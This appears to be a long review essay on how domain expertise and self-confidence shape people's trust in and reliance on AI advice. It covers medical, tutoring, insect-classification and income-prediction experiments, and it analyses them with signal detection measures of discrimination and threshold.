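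The physicians could in principle have worked this out from the patients' recoveries. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 70 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but they gave it to 78% and 37% of the two groups and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. The correct rating was zero.

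Physicians who followed the labels also left too few patients untreated to see how many would have recovered without the drug. Treating 89% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated. In the second experiment, physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective. A doctor who trusts a classification and acts on it can keep seeing results that appear to confirm it.

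Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users, but the new experiments included no novices, so they cannot show whether physicians did better or worse. The physicians' behaviour may also have been partly sensible. They knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested, and clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. That could justify treating more of the patients who had the favourable label at first, but it does not explain the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing whether 60 patients recovered.

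Relevant knowledge is not always enough to resist wrong advice, either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

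Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large as these averages suggest.

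The trial shows that qualified physicians with some instruction about AI were still susceptible to faulty advice, even when they did not have to look at it. It provides little evidence about the effect of experience, since every participant was a qualified physician and the abstract does not compare senior and junior ones. It also does not show that the AI course was useless, since, as Sánchez notes, there was no group of physicians who had not taken it.

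### Who counts as a novice?

The inexperienced people in most of these studies are doctors or medical students, who know far more medicine than the general public. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports separate experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while lay people's accuracy fell. These were separate experiments, so the two groups can be compared only loosely. But the researchers also gave the diagnostic task to medical students, who deferred to wrong advice more than the experienced physicians did. The students had studied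 medicine but lacked years of practice, which suggests that practice adds some resistance beyond what formal knowledge provides.

The physicians resisted wrong advice less well when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Timing may therefore help explain why they did better than the doctors in some other experiments, since the radiologists in the studies by Gaube and by Dratsch made their decisions with the advice already in front of them. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the Swedish doctors first judged every eardrum on their own and still gave up about half of their correct answers.

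### What years of experience stand in for

Experienced doctors differ from trainees in more than knowledge. A doctor with 20 years of experience is more senior and probably more used to overruling other people's suggestions, and some less skilled colleagues may have left the job.

Years in practice can also be a poor measure of relevant experience. Hedman and colleagues point out that someone can have a long career in primary care without examining many eardrums. In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall, but years did not predict who would follow bad advice. Similarly, in the large chest X-ray study by Yu and colleagues, experience did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from AI.

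It seems to matter more whether a person's knowledge covers the cases that the AI gets wrong. The eardrum study provides some slight evidence for this. Unaided, the most experienced doctors outscored the least experienced by only 7 points on the 18 images that the AI would get right, but by 16 points on the three it would get wrong. They happened to know more about the images where knowledge could help them reject the AI's advice. Their advantage might have been much smaller if the AI had been wrong about three different images.

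This view helps explain the uneven results. Experience helped a great deal when normal blood vessels looked like aneurysms, because specialists can tell the two apart, but physicians had no knowledge of an invented disease to draw on. An AI that makes mistakes on cases everyone finds difficult will mislead experts almost as often as novices. The errors that researchers plant in studies may not resemble those a real system makes.

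### How often experts follow AI less

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of health professionals using AI to make decisions. Expertise was the factor examined most often, in 34 of them. Ten looked at whether expertise affected what clinicians did with the AI's recommendations. Five of these found that experts agreed with the AI, or moved towards its answer, less often than non-experts, and the other five found no clear relation.

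The effect may still exist despite the five-to-five split. A study that found "no clear relation" may have been too small to detect one, and the studies defined expertise differently, some by years of experience and others by level of training.

These counts also concern following the AI in general, so they may reflect only a stricter threshold for accepting advice. Across all 45 studies, Jackson and colleagues found only two that measured whether clinicians agreed with incorrect advice. They also cite two that found experts less likely than non-experts to follow such advice. In one of those, the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the radiologists' advantage was no larger with bad advice than with good.

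The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which excludes the mammography experiment and would exclude those on aneurysms and autism. It also covered studies only up to May 2025, before the eardrum study appeared. It therefore lacks most of the studies with the clearest differences between seniors and juniors. Those studies are also mostly the smallest, and small studies tend to attract attention when they find large effects.

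The evidence on performance is just as mixed. Nine studies found that AI improved the decisions of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how good the clinician is compared with the AI. An expert who is already very accurate has little to gain from following the AI's advice.

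Findings on attitudes are more consistent. Of the five studies that compared experts' attitudes with non-experts', four found that experts trusted the AI less or considered it less helpful, and one found no relation between expertise and trust.

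## Do people who know the subject trust AI less?

Experts often report less trust in AI than other people do. Most of the medical studies that compared attitudes found this, and in the lending experiment, people who were given domain knowledge also trusted the AI less. Lower trust is an improvement only if people would otherwise trust the AI more than its reliability justifies.

The experiments that examine trust most closely have conflicting results. In one, people who had studied the subject trusted an AI less than novices did, but in a more recent one, people who rated their own knowledge highly trusted the AI slightly more.

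### An insect classifier that was usually wrong

For *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. The team's entomologist had actually written the labels, 19 of them right (47.5%) and 21 wrong. She had also marked the parts of each photograph that she would use to identify the animal, and the researchers presented these marks as the AI's explanation. Some mistakes were hard to spot, such as a metalmark butterfly labeled "brown argus butterfly".

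The researchers analysed results from 111 people, of whom 55 had taken at least a year of university coursework in entomology and 56 knew little or nothing about it. About half of each group saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. At the end, they estimated its accuracy and filled in a longer trust questionnaire.

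The novices trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy. The order of the labels did not significantly affect their trust. Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 said so in their comments. Those who saw the errors first had low trust at the start, and it rose only slightly even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Of these 27 people, 11 expressed strong distrust, eight said their trust had grown a little, and five said it had fallen. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

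Some of this difference would appear even if first impressions had no lasting effect. If a participant's trust always matched the share of labels that had been right so far, it would average about 80% over the eight ratings when the right labels came first and 17% when the wrong ones did. The end of the task provides better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Experienced participants who had started with the errors still gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had started with the right labels. However, the effect of order on the final trust questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The lasting damage from early errors is therefore less certain than the difference between experienced people and novices, which was large on that questionnaire.

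Even that difference has another possible explanation, because most of the novices were studying computing and may have had different expectations of AI from the start. The abstract also attributes "over-reliance" to the novices, but they only rated the labels and made no decisions that the AI could have changed, so the experiment is evidence about trust rather than reliance.

### A person has to see an error to react to it

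A wrong label lowers someone's trust only if they suspect it is wrong. Someone who can't identify butterflies finds "brown argus" as plausible as "metalmark", so they can mistake a long run of such errors for successes, while an entomologist notices the errors as they happen. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might react as the experienced participants did if they could judge the errors correctly.

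Fritz Becker's doctoral research on how people judge an AI's competence suggests the same thing. He proposes that observers try to simulate the AI's decisions in their own minds, according to *Human-AI collaboration requires expertise* (2025), a news item from the German research institute IWM. This is hard for someone who doesn't know how to make the decision themselves.

Spotting more errors does not always reduce trust, though. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, had 96 English speakers judge an AI's readings of both handwritten Arabic numerals, which they knew, and numerals in Kannada, a script from southern India. For the Kannada numerals, participants had a labelled example of each. Nine of the 21 readings in each script were wrong. Participants identified 77% of the errors in the Arabic numerals and 43% in the Kannada ones, but their trust in the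 system did not differ significantly between the two.

The likely reason is that unfamiliarity also made people doubt readings that were right. They rated how correct each reading seemed on a five-point scale:

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings (12) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Wrong readings (9) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average over all 21 | 3.66 | 3.78 |

The last row, which combines the paper's averages, is almost the same for both scripts. The AI seemed about equally good overall, but people were much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when they could read the numerals. A questionnaire about overall trust in the system would not detect that improvement.

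### Chess players

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, studied chess players who received advice from an AI system. They surveyed the players and observed their behaviour in an online experiment, and found that expertise lowered trust in the system. A strong player can check a suggested move by working out the likely replies. Whether the lower trust was a mistake depends on whether the system suggested better moves than the players would have chosen themselves.

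The evidence that expertise also made people follow advice less is weaker. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies, including the chess study, for the claim that domain expertise reduces both trust and the likelihood of following recommendations. But one of the three, the insect experiment, did not measure whether people followed recommendations, so the citations support the claim about trust better.

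According to Ford and Keane's summary of the chess study, explanations raised trust among experts but not non-experts. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that experts' trust tended to depend on whether an explanation agreed with what they already knew. Being able to check an AI's reasoning can therefore increase an expert's trust when the reasoning looks right to them.

### When more knowledge went with more trust

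People who knew the subject may have trusted the AI less in an experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people recruited online to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, participants saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debts, and decided whether the student was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, which was right for 11 and wrong for four.

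About half the participants saw the prediction immediately. The rest gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the prediction. Some participants in each group also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether their decisions were correct.

After the last student, participants filled in a trust questionnaire and rated how strongly they agreed that they had the domain knowledge the task required. Those who rated their knowledge higher also reported more trust in the AI (β = 0.24). Read in the usual way, this means that someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge would be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in trust. The effect is small, and the full statistical model accounted for only 8% of the variation in trust. Self-rated knowledge had no significant effect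 on over-reliance.

### How both results could be right

The two AIs differed greatly in quality. The insect classifier was wrong more often than right, so people who could judge it had good reason to distrust it. The dropout predictor was 73% accurate, slightly better than the 67% participants achieved before seeing its advice. If knowledge brings people's trust closer to what an AI deserves, it should lower trust in a bad AI and may raise trust in a decent one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of skilled quiz players working with AI, somewhat supports this. Players' trust improved by 10% between the first round and the seventh, and more skilled players were better calibrated than less skilled ones.

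The way people judge the AI may matter just as much. Someone who has already chosen between two answers can check how often the AI agrees. If a is the person's own accuracy, p is the AI's, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

share of cases in which they agree = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

With the 73%-accurate dropout predictor, a person who is right 60% of the time would agree with the AI on about 55% of cases, while a person who is right 90% of the time would agree on about 68%. The more knowledgeable person sees more agreement and may reasonably conclude that the AI is good.

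A person with no answer of their own may instead accept whatever the AI offers unless something looks wrong. If they notice a share d of its errors and never mistake a right answer for a wrong one, then

apparent accuracy of the AI = 1 − d × (1 − p)

The insect classifier would seem about 84% accurate to someone who notices 30% of its errors, and about 53% accurate to someone who notices 90% of them. In this case, knowledge lowers a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy and brings it closer to the true figure.

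This could explain why the link between knowledge and trust in the dropout study depended on whether participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Spillner and colleagues report an interaction (β = −0.22) which implies that the link nearly disappears among those who saw the prediction immediately. The researchers suggest that people who found the students' records easier to assess trusted the AI more because it confirmed their own reasoning. These results don't test the two formulas directly, but the formulas may help explain why knowledge can either raise or lower trust.

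The errors were also easier to spot in the insect task, where an entomologist can see from the photograph that the label is wrong. Nobody can tell from a second-year student's record whether that student will graduate, since students with good grades sometimes leave and those with poor grades sometimes recover. Even an experienced student adviser might have found little to object to in the four wrong predictions, and the explanations listed only facts that favoured the AI's answer.

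Finally, the studies measured different kinds of knowledge. The insect experiment selected people by coursework, whereas the dropout study asked participants to rate their own expertise. Two-thirds of the dropout study's participants considered themselves knowledgeable enough for the task, and only 29 explicitly disagreed. They gave this rating after working with the AI, so they could have felt more knowledgeable because it had kept agreeing with them, rather than trusting it more because they were knowledgeable. The dropout study is therefore weak evidence that trained advisers would trust such a system more.

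### The gap between trust and reliance

Participants in the dropout study who reported more trust also agreed with the AI more often, but the correlation was only r = 0.25. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen participants would also agree more with the AI about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and agreement were unrelated.

The true link could be somewhat stronger, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of a person's willingness to follow advice. If every participant had the same 73% chance of agreeing with each prediction, chance alone would give their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, close to the actual 12.5. People can also agree with the AI because they reached the same answer themselves. Spillner and colleagues therefore also looked at how often participants who answered first changed their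 minds when the AI disagreed. They did so 35% of the time, and the correlation with trust was again 0.25.

Trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants who described themselves as more expert investors moved less towards the AI's advice but rated the AI higher on moral trust, which is roughly confidence in an adviser's integrity rather than its skill. The difference was moderate, at 0.41 standard deviations. An investor might believe that an assistant means no harm and still prefer their own forecast.

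People may also stop following advice because considering it is tiring. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants who saw themselves as experts accepted less of an AI's personal-finance advice as the task went on. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right, so seeing the AI make mistakes cannot explain the decline. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgement.

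In the dropout study, participants who judged a case before seeing the AI's advice had about 58% higher odds of ending up with the AI's answer when it was wrong. An earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced over-reliance, and it is often suggested for that purpose. The dropout study's agreement and accuracy figures imply that participants overall followed about 82% of the AI's right predictions and half of its wrong ones. If so, the higher odds correspond to following roughly 56% of the wrong predictions after answering first and 44% otherwise.

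Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Their measure also counts people who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer, which Schemmer and colleagues would not call over-reliance. The result still conflicts with the dermatology study, where physicians resisted wrong advice better if they had formed their own view first. Those physicians had medical training to rely on, while participants in the dropout study were right only two-thirds of the time on their own and may have had less reason to defend their first answers.

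## Is it knowledge or confidence that makes people reject the AI?

People who know a subject may resist an AI's bad advice because their knowledge helps them tell right advice from wrong, or because their self-confidence makes them less willing to accept advice, right or wrong. Self-confidence could have this effect even if they knew no more than anyone else.

### Measuring discrimination and threshold

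Signal detection theory offers a way to separate knowledge from confidence. Researchers developed it in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. An operator who reports more of the real aircraft than a colleague may be better at recognising them, or may report anything that looks like one. Comparing the two operators' false alarms helps to show which explanation is right.

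*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI assistants. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. If c is again the share of right advice that a person follows and w the share of wrong advice, then

discrimination: d′ = z(c) − z(w)

threshold = −½ × [z(c) + z(w)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The theory assumes that a person finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and follows it if it is convincing enough to pass a threshold. Right advice seems more convincing on average, and d′ is the distance between the averages for right and wrong advice. If d′ is zero, the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A higher threshold means the person is harder to persuade, and a negative one means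 they lean towards following the AI.

Suppose someone follows 84% of an AI's right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Here are two ways in which that person might come to follow only 31% of the wrong advice:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Threshold | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77% |
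| After becoming more suspicious | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| After learning to spot errors | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 81% |

Over-reliance falls equally in both cases, but the suspicious person makes worse decisions than before. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same theory to assess how well people check AI-assisted work. It describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

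### Tutors who were warier but no better at spotting errors

A tutoring experiment provides the figures for this calculation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge how tutors had praised students for solving a maths problem. By their standard, effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort rather than their ability, so "good job" does not qualify. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided which responses met the standard.

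Each participant judged five sets of 20 responses. They judged one set without AI. On another, they saw a label from GPT-4, a large language model, marking each response as effective or not. On the other three, the label came with written reasons, highlighted words, or both. The researchers arranged each set so that the AI was right on 16 responses and wrong on four.

| | Trained tutors | Non-tutors |
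|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's label | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Right labels followed | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Wrong labels followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| d′ with the label | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Threshold with the label | −0.62 | −0.90 |

Chen and colleagues do not report d′ or thresholds. The last two rows are separate calculations from their group averages.

The tutors followed fewer wrong labels, but this alone doesn't show that expertise helped, because they also rejected 20.6% of the right labels, compared with 13.4% for the non-tutors. Over 100 decisions, the more cautious tutors would correct about two more of the AI's mistakes than the non-tutors would, but introduce about six more new ones. Both differences in reliance were statistically significant, but the resulting difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.097).

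The two groups' d′ values are almost identical, while the tutors' threshold is clearly stricter. The tutors were warier of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors may have been sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. Either could explain the stricter threshold, but the experiment did not measure self-confidence.

In the raw percentages, the tutors look slightly better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They followed right labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the non-tutors. This advantage disappears in d′ because z gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale, where the non-tutors' figures lie. The estimates are also imprecise because there were so few wrong labels. Judging by how much participants varied, the true difference in d′ could be as large as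 about 0.35 in either direction, so the tutors could still have a modest advantage. The difference in threshold is less likely to be due to chance.

Participants also made many of these mistakes without seeing the AI's label. On the responses that the AI would label wrongly, unassisted tutors were wrong 51.6% of the time and unassisted non-tutors 53.6%. Much of what the experiment counts as following wrong advice is therefore due to hard questions. Seeing the label raised the error rate on these responses by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. When the AI was right, seeing the label lowered the error rate by 4.5 points for tutors and 9 for non-tutors. The AI influenced non-tutors more in both cases, as we would expect if the two groups differed in threshold.

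The same calculation can be run on answers given without AI, based on whether each answer matched the AI's label, which participants did not see. This gives a d′ of 0.63 for tutors and 0.67 for non-tutors, both higher than when participants saw the label. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have made people worse at telling when it was right and when it was wrong, even though their accuracy rose slightly because the AI was usually right.

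Tutoring expertise may still help people spot AI errors. Before starting, everyone completed a short training module on effective praise, with guidelines and examples. This gave the non-tutors some domain knowledge, and the groups' similar scores without AI suggest that they knew enough for this task. The tutors' experience may cover many things that the task did not require. The groups also differed in average age (22 for the tutors and 39 for the non-tutors) and in how the researchers recruited them. Either difference might affect how willing people are to follow an AI.

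Adding written reasons to the label moved people in the other direction. Tutors followed 75.0% of wrong labels, up from 66.0%, and wrongly rejected 15.6% of right ones, down from 20.6%. Non-tutors followed 79.7% of wrong labels, up from 75.5%, and wrongly rejected 11.5% of right ones, down from 13.4%. Across the conditions with AI, written reasoning significantly raised over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Among tutors, the threshold fell from −0.62 to −0.84 and d′ fell from 0.41 to 0.34. The reasons mostly made the AI more persuasive, whether or not it was right, and participants took nearly twice as long over each response. Highlighted words had no clear effect on reliance.

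The eardrum study suggests that experience can also improve discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The shares of answers that participants changed when the AI disagreed with them imply a d′ of about −0.25 for medical students and 0.33 for the most experienced doctors. The negative d′ means that the students gave up right answers for wrong advice more readily than wrong answers for right advice. The two groups' thresholds were almost the same, at −0.08 for the students and −0.09 for the doctors. These values count only disagreements, so they are not directly comparable with the tutors', and some of the underlying figures are uncertain. Still, the pattern is quite different from the tutors', as it is in the mammography experiment, where senior radiologists did much better only when the suggestions were wrong.

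### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

Research on self-confidence and automation predates modern AI assistants. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run three controllers automatically or by hand, and they rated their trust in the automatic controls and their confidence in their own ability. Lee and Neville Moray drew on this work for an influential 1994 paper.

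In the second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. The third experiment reproduced the pattern with different faults in the plant. The model's high explanatory power came partly from the individual biases, which corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

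According to this research, people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) supports this with three newer experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on detecting hostile ships. Participants used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. But Patton also cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still used it some of the time.

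Self-confidence often doesn't match ability, so the rule can lead to bad decisions. In work by Riley that Patton reviews, people's self-confidence influenced whether they used automation but didn't accurately reflect their competence, and their accuracy by hand didn't correlate with their use of automation. De Vries and colleagues found something similar in a route-planning task, where people who did badly by hand were no more likely to use the automation. In these experiments, people's beliefs about their ability seem to have influenced their use of automation more than the ability itself did.

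Self-confidence can also depend on the order of tasks. Patton describes a study by Moray and colleagues in which operators felt more confident in their own performance if they had done the task by hand before using the automation. In that study, the system's reliability affected operators' trust in it but not their self-confidence. Making a system more reliable might therefore persuade people who distrust it, but not those who work by hand because they overrate their own skill.

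This research shows that confidence can affect reliance independently of knowledge, but choosing whether to switch on a controller is different from judging individual recommendations. A person who turns automation off rejects its good and bad decisions together. This choice is therefore useful for studying people's thresholds for relying on automation, but it reveals little about whether knowledgeable people can choose which advice to reject.

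### The illusion of competence

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether this overestimation leads people to reject useful AI advice. The researchers gave 249 people logic problems with four possible answers each. Participants answered each problem alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of every six problems.

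After the first six problems, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers compared this estimate with the actual score and divided people into three groups:

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated accurately | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
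| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The overestimators switched to the AI's answer least often, and He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's own ability leads to under-reliance. But the overestimators also kept the fewest of their right answers when the AI was wrong, whereas stubbornness alone should have made them keep more than the other groups. This last result is based on very little data, since the AI was wrong on only two of the six problems and the measure counts only those that the participant had first answered correctly.

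A more basic problem is that the study identifies overestimators by comparing people's estimates with scores that already include the effect of the AI's advice. Suppose two people each expect to get four answers right and have three right before seeing the advice. One accepts two good corrections, finishes with five and counts as an underestimator. The other rejects both corrections, finishes with three and counts as an overestimator. They were equally confident and differed only in how they used the AI. Poor reliance can therefore make people look overconfident, just as overconfidence can lead to poor reliance.

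He and colleagues also tested a tutorial on four more problems, which gave participants the right answers and explained their mistakes. People who had misjudged their first score were off by an average of 1.67 questions before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. Those who had overestimated themselves then handled disagreements with the AI somewhat better, but the improvement was not significant by the study's stricter standard. Those who had underestimated themselves did worse, with accuracy falling from 73% to 55%.

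He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators too sure of themselves or put them off the AI by exposing its mistakes. Chance could also produce much of this pattern. Even without a tutorial, people who score unusually well on six questions will tend to do less well on the next six, and those who score badly will tend to improve. Selecting people by how far their first score differed from their estimate makes this likely. He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set of problems between everyone who had the tutorial and everyone who did not.

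The doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes more broadly, from a series of studies, that misjudging the AI's competence can lead to over-reliance and misjudging one's own can lead to under-reliance. This is plausible, and the automation research supports the second part, but the logic-problem experiment is weaker evidence for it than the large differences in the table suggest.

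### Correcting people's confidence

If misplaced confidence makes people use AI badly, correcting it should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested this in three studies in which people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers measured how far participants' confidence was from their accuracy. A well-calibrated person who is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions should be right on about 80 of them.

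In the first study, 94 people made 20 predictions with help from an AI that was right on 15. People whose confidence was less well calibrated were more likely both to under-rely and to over-rely on the AI. The second study tested three ways of improving calibration among 241 people working without AI. Some had to consider why their prediction might be wrong, some bet on their predictions, and others practised with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. All three methods improved accuracy, but only the first and third improved calibration. People who received no help rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two groups with improved calibration did, although it was actually less appropriate.

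The third study combined feedback with AI advice. Among 117 people, those who had the feedback session were better calibrated than those who had not. They made fewer errors when the AI was right and about as many when it was wrong. They were also more inclined to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence rating, their own or the AI's. That is sensible if both ratings are accurate, but when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence, people who had received feedback made more errors than people who had not.

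The feedback session may have helped mainly by making people better at the task, which would be an effect of knowledge rather than of better-calibrated confidence. It showed people the right answers, so it probably taught them something about predicting incomes. Even before they saw the AI's advice, they were more accurate than people without feedback, and they got 78% right alone, compared with 75% for the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, their final decisions were not significantly more accurate than those of people without feedback, and they switched to the AI's answer about as often. Ma and colleagues also list better unaided accuracy as one reason for the improvement, and suggest using calibration exercises as training.

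### Confidence borrowed from the AI

Confidence can also change during the work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make 120 income predictions in three rounds of 40. They worked alone in the first and third rounds. In the second, they saw an AI's predictions with a confidence rating for each. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was about 80%, so its ratings were roughly accurate overall. The participants were right 64% of the time on their own.

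During the second round, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence, and it stayed closer to that average in the third round, when the AI was gone. Most participants became more confident, although some who had been more confident than the AI became less so. Their accuracy did not change. In the first round, more confident people were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this correlation almost disappeared in the later rounds. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the AI's effect on their confidence.

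Every group in the experiment saw the AI in the second round, so practice could account for some of the change. Even so, the result makes it harder to explain reliance by self-confidence, since people may feel sure because they know the subject or because they have just watched an AI answer confidently. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI assistance tends to raise people's views of their own competence and make those views more similar across skill levels. If so, self-ratings made after working with an AI would be a particularly poor way to identify experts.

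Trust in the AI and self-confidence can also rise together. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans, some after reading AI-generated advice. Those who relied more on the advice tended to become more confident in both themselves and the AI. The older rule about automation compares the two kinds of confidence, so it gives no clear prediction when both rise.

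Reliance can also change without a change in self-confidence. In the personal-finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, one version of the AI withheld advice on some questions, which affected how readily self-described experts accepted the advice it did give. The researchers found no evidence that this happened because people became more or less sure of their own first answers.

### Why skill gets in the way

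The two income-prediction experiments seem to conflict on how poorly calibrated confidence relates to reliance. In the first study by Ma and colleagues, it was associated with more under-reliance and more over-reliance. Among the 90 people in the experiment by Li and colleagues who used the AI as an adviser, it was associated with more under-reliance (r = 0.34) but less over-reliance (r = −0.23). Li and colleagues attribute their result to overconfidence, since most participants were surer of themselves than their accuracy justified, and overconfident people will reject both good and bad advice. If so, these participants had a higher threshold for accepting advice.

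Differences in skill alone could produce both results. When most people are overconfident, those who are worse at the task will usually be worse calibrated, because their accuracy falls further below their confidence. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer, whatever the person first answered, so weaker participants will tend to score higher on both over-reliance and under-reliance. Li and colleagues count over-reliance only when someone abandons a right answer. Weaker participants have fewer right answers to abandon and more wrong ones to keep, so they show less over-reliance and more under-reliance.

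### Evidence that would separate knowledge from confidence

A convincing test would have to change knowledge and confidence separately. Researchers could teach some participants facts that help them judge the cases and give others an equally long text that doesn't help. Within each group, they could raise some people's confidence without teaching them anything, for example by telling them they did well on a practice test regardless of their score. They would need to tell participants about the deception afterwards. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) studies how much people and AI could gain if designers shaped users' self-confidence. It reasons that highly confident people may ignore correct advice, while unconfident people may accept wrong advice too easily.

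Participants would need to answer each question and state their confidence before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers could then look at the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and compare people who had been equally accurate at first. If knowledge makes people reject the AI, those who learned useful facts should reject more wrong advice but not much more right advice, so their d′ should rise. If confidence makes people reject it, those told that they had done well should reject more of both, so their threshold should rise with little change in d′.

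Researchers could better separate knowledge from confidence by choosing which errors the AI makes. In a lending experiment, for example, participants could learn to recognise borrowers with too much debt. Some of the AI's bad recommendations could involve such borrowers, while others involve a problem the lesson did not cover, such as an unreliable source of income. Knowledge from the lesson should help participants mainly with the first kind of error, whereas greater confidence alone would give them no reason to reject one kind more than the other.

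Such a study would also need far more wrong advice than most experiments include. With four wrong labels per condition, as in the tutoring experiment, a person can only follow 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the wrong advice, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to each count to avoid this, which would turn four out of four into 4.5 out of five, or 90%. This makes z finite, but it can't show whether someone who followed four wrong labels would also have followed the next four.

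## How does knowing the subject differ from seeing an explanation?

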